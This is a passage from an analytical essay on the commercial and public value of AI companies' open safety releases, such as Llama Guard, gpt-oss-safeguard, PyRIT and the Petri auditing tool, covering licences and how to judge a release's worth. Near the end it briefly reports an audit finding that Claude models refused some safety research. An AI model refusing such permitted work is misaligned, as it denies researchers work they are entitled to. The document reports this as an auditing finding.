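They give several examples from software history. IBM invested $1 billion in the free operating system Linux in 1999, largely to weaken Microsoft. Google released Android openly and gained a strong position in mobile phones because developers wrote apps that attracted more users. Meta also openly released PyTorch, its software for building AI models. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that PyTorch had become the industry standard and that this was "very valuable for us", because outsiders' work fitted easily into Meta's systems.

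Widder and colleagues also quote a leaked memo in which a Google engineer wrote that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" when its first Llama model leaked. Outsiders improved the model, and Meta could put the improvements into its products.

Parts of this critique fit the safety tools well. Outside contributors work on PyRIT, which Microsoft also sells as part of Azure. Llama Guard made Llama easier to adopt, and its licence requires anyone who distributes the guard to display Llama's name. Researchers who want a large set of ready-made autoencoders have a reason to study Google's Gemma models over others. They also depend on Google for the next set, because few of them could pay to train one.

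The argument about computing power applies much less to guards. Shieldstral runs on one graphics processor, and a university group could retrain a small guard. The argument about standards is also weak for Llama Guard, because Meta replaced its own categories with a list from the MLCommons consortium. It is even weaker for guards that apply whatever policy the deployer writes.

Widder and colleagues complain that companies call very different things "open", and the licences of guard models differ in the same way. The Open Source Initiative, a standards body, published a definition in October 2024 that requires code, parameters and information about the training data, along with the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). The licences of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma restrict use, which is enough to disqualify them. Granite Guardian, gpt-oss-safeguard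 and Shieldstral have the permissive Apache licence, so whether they meet the definition depends on how much their makers disclose about code and data.

Openness can also serve a political purpose. Widder and colleagues wrote their paper partly because large technology companies were lobbying for the EU's AI Act to exempt open-source AI. Meta's return to open models in August 2026 is a more recent example. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day that criticised American "restrictions". *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's note, describes the release as mainly a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that it doesn't control. Meta released Muse Glimmer without a new guard model, which suggests that free guards were not a major part of its case for openness.

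### How the companies explain themselves

Meta presented Purple Llama as a way to help other developers. It also said it had "prioritized" cybersecurity and prompt safety in its own products, which is vaguer than saying it ran Llama Guard on them. IBM has been more open about its commercial interest.

OpenAI has said the least in response to criticism. When Nolan reported on doubts about gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025, including about its commercial motive, the company referred Fortune to its announcement and technical report. Those documents explain what the guard does and how well it performs, but not how OpenAI weighed the commercial benefit. Anthropic went further by handing Petri to Meridian Labs.

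None of these explanations includes the tool's cost or the number of people who worked on it, so they don't show whether the releases diverted money or staff from alignment research.

### Telling a useful release from an empty one

A tool released for commercial reasons can still be useful. IBM's investment in Linux was partly an attack on a competitor, yet anyone could use the improved software. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of open source are often mixed with corporate influence. OpenAI's image classifier for child abuse material, for example, improves the company's reputation, but it also nearly halves the number of images that reviewers have to look at, according to OpenAI's figures.

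OpenAI published enough about that classifier for others to judge it. Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms had relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find new abuse images, and that the makers of those tools were reluctant to be the first to publish evidence. OpenAI's documentation gave outsiders the information they needed to use such a system well. It included the classifier's much lower recall for Black children, a result that a release meant only for publicity would probably have left out.

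The company also published guidance on handling flagged images. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that child-protection groups including Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation contributed to it. The guidance covers reporting and review procedures and, according to El Observador, how to protect the people who review the images. A small platform may never have handled such a case, so it could need this guidance as much as the classifier.

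The value of a release also depends on what deployers would have used without it. Suppose a company receives 1,000 harmful messages a month. A new open guard catches 690 of them, and a free hosted service would have caught 600. If the company could have used the hosted service, the release stops 90 more messages a month. If privacy rules prohibited that service and the company had no other filter, the release stops all 690. A hospital bound by such rules is therefore a better test of an open guard's value than a company that already sends its messages to OpenAI.

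By this standard, the first Llama Guard was clearly useful. In 2023 it gave deployers a filter they could run and adapt themselves, with accuracy close to that of the established hosted service. Llama Guard 4 adds much less for a deployer choosing a guard today, because newer open guards have done better in outside tests. It would add even less if deployers relied on it for images or languages where, by Meta's published figures, it misses more than half of the harmful material. Careful deployers can use those figures to avoid that mistake.

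Petri needs a different test because it doesn't block anything. An audit is useful if it finds a fault that the developer then fixes or that changes a decision about releasing the model. UK AISI's finding that Claude models refused some safety research could lead to such a fix. If Anthropic publishes what it changed after an audit, and outsiders then find the fault less often in scenarios they wrote themselves, that would be much stronger evidence of Petri's value than a good score on its built-in scenarios.
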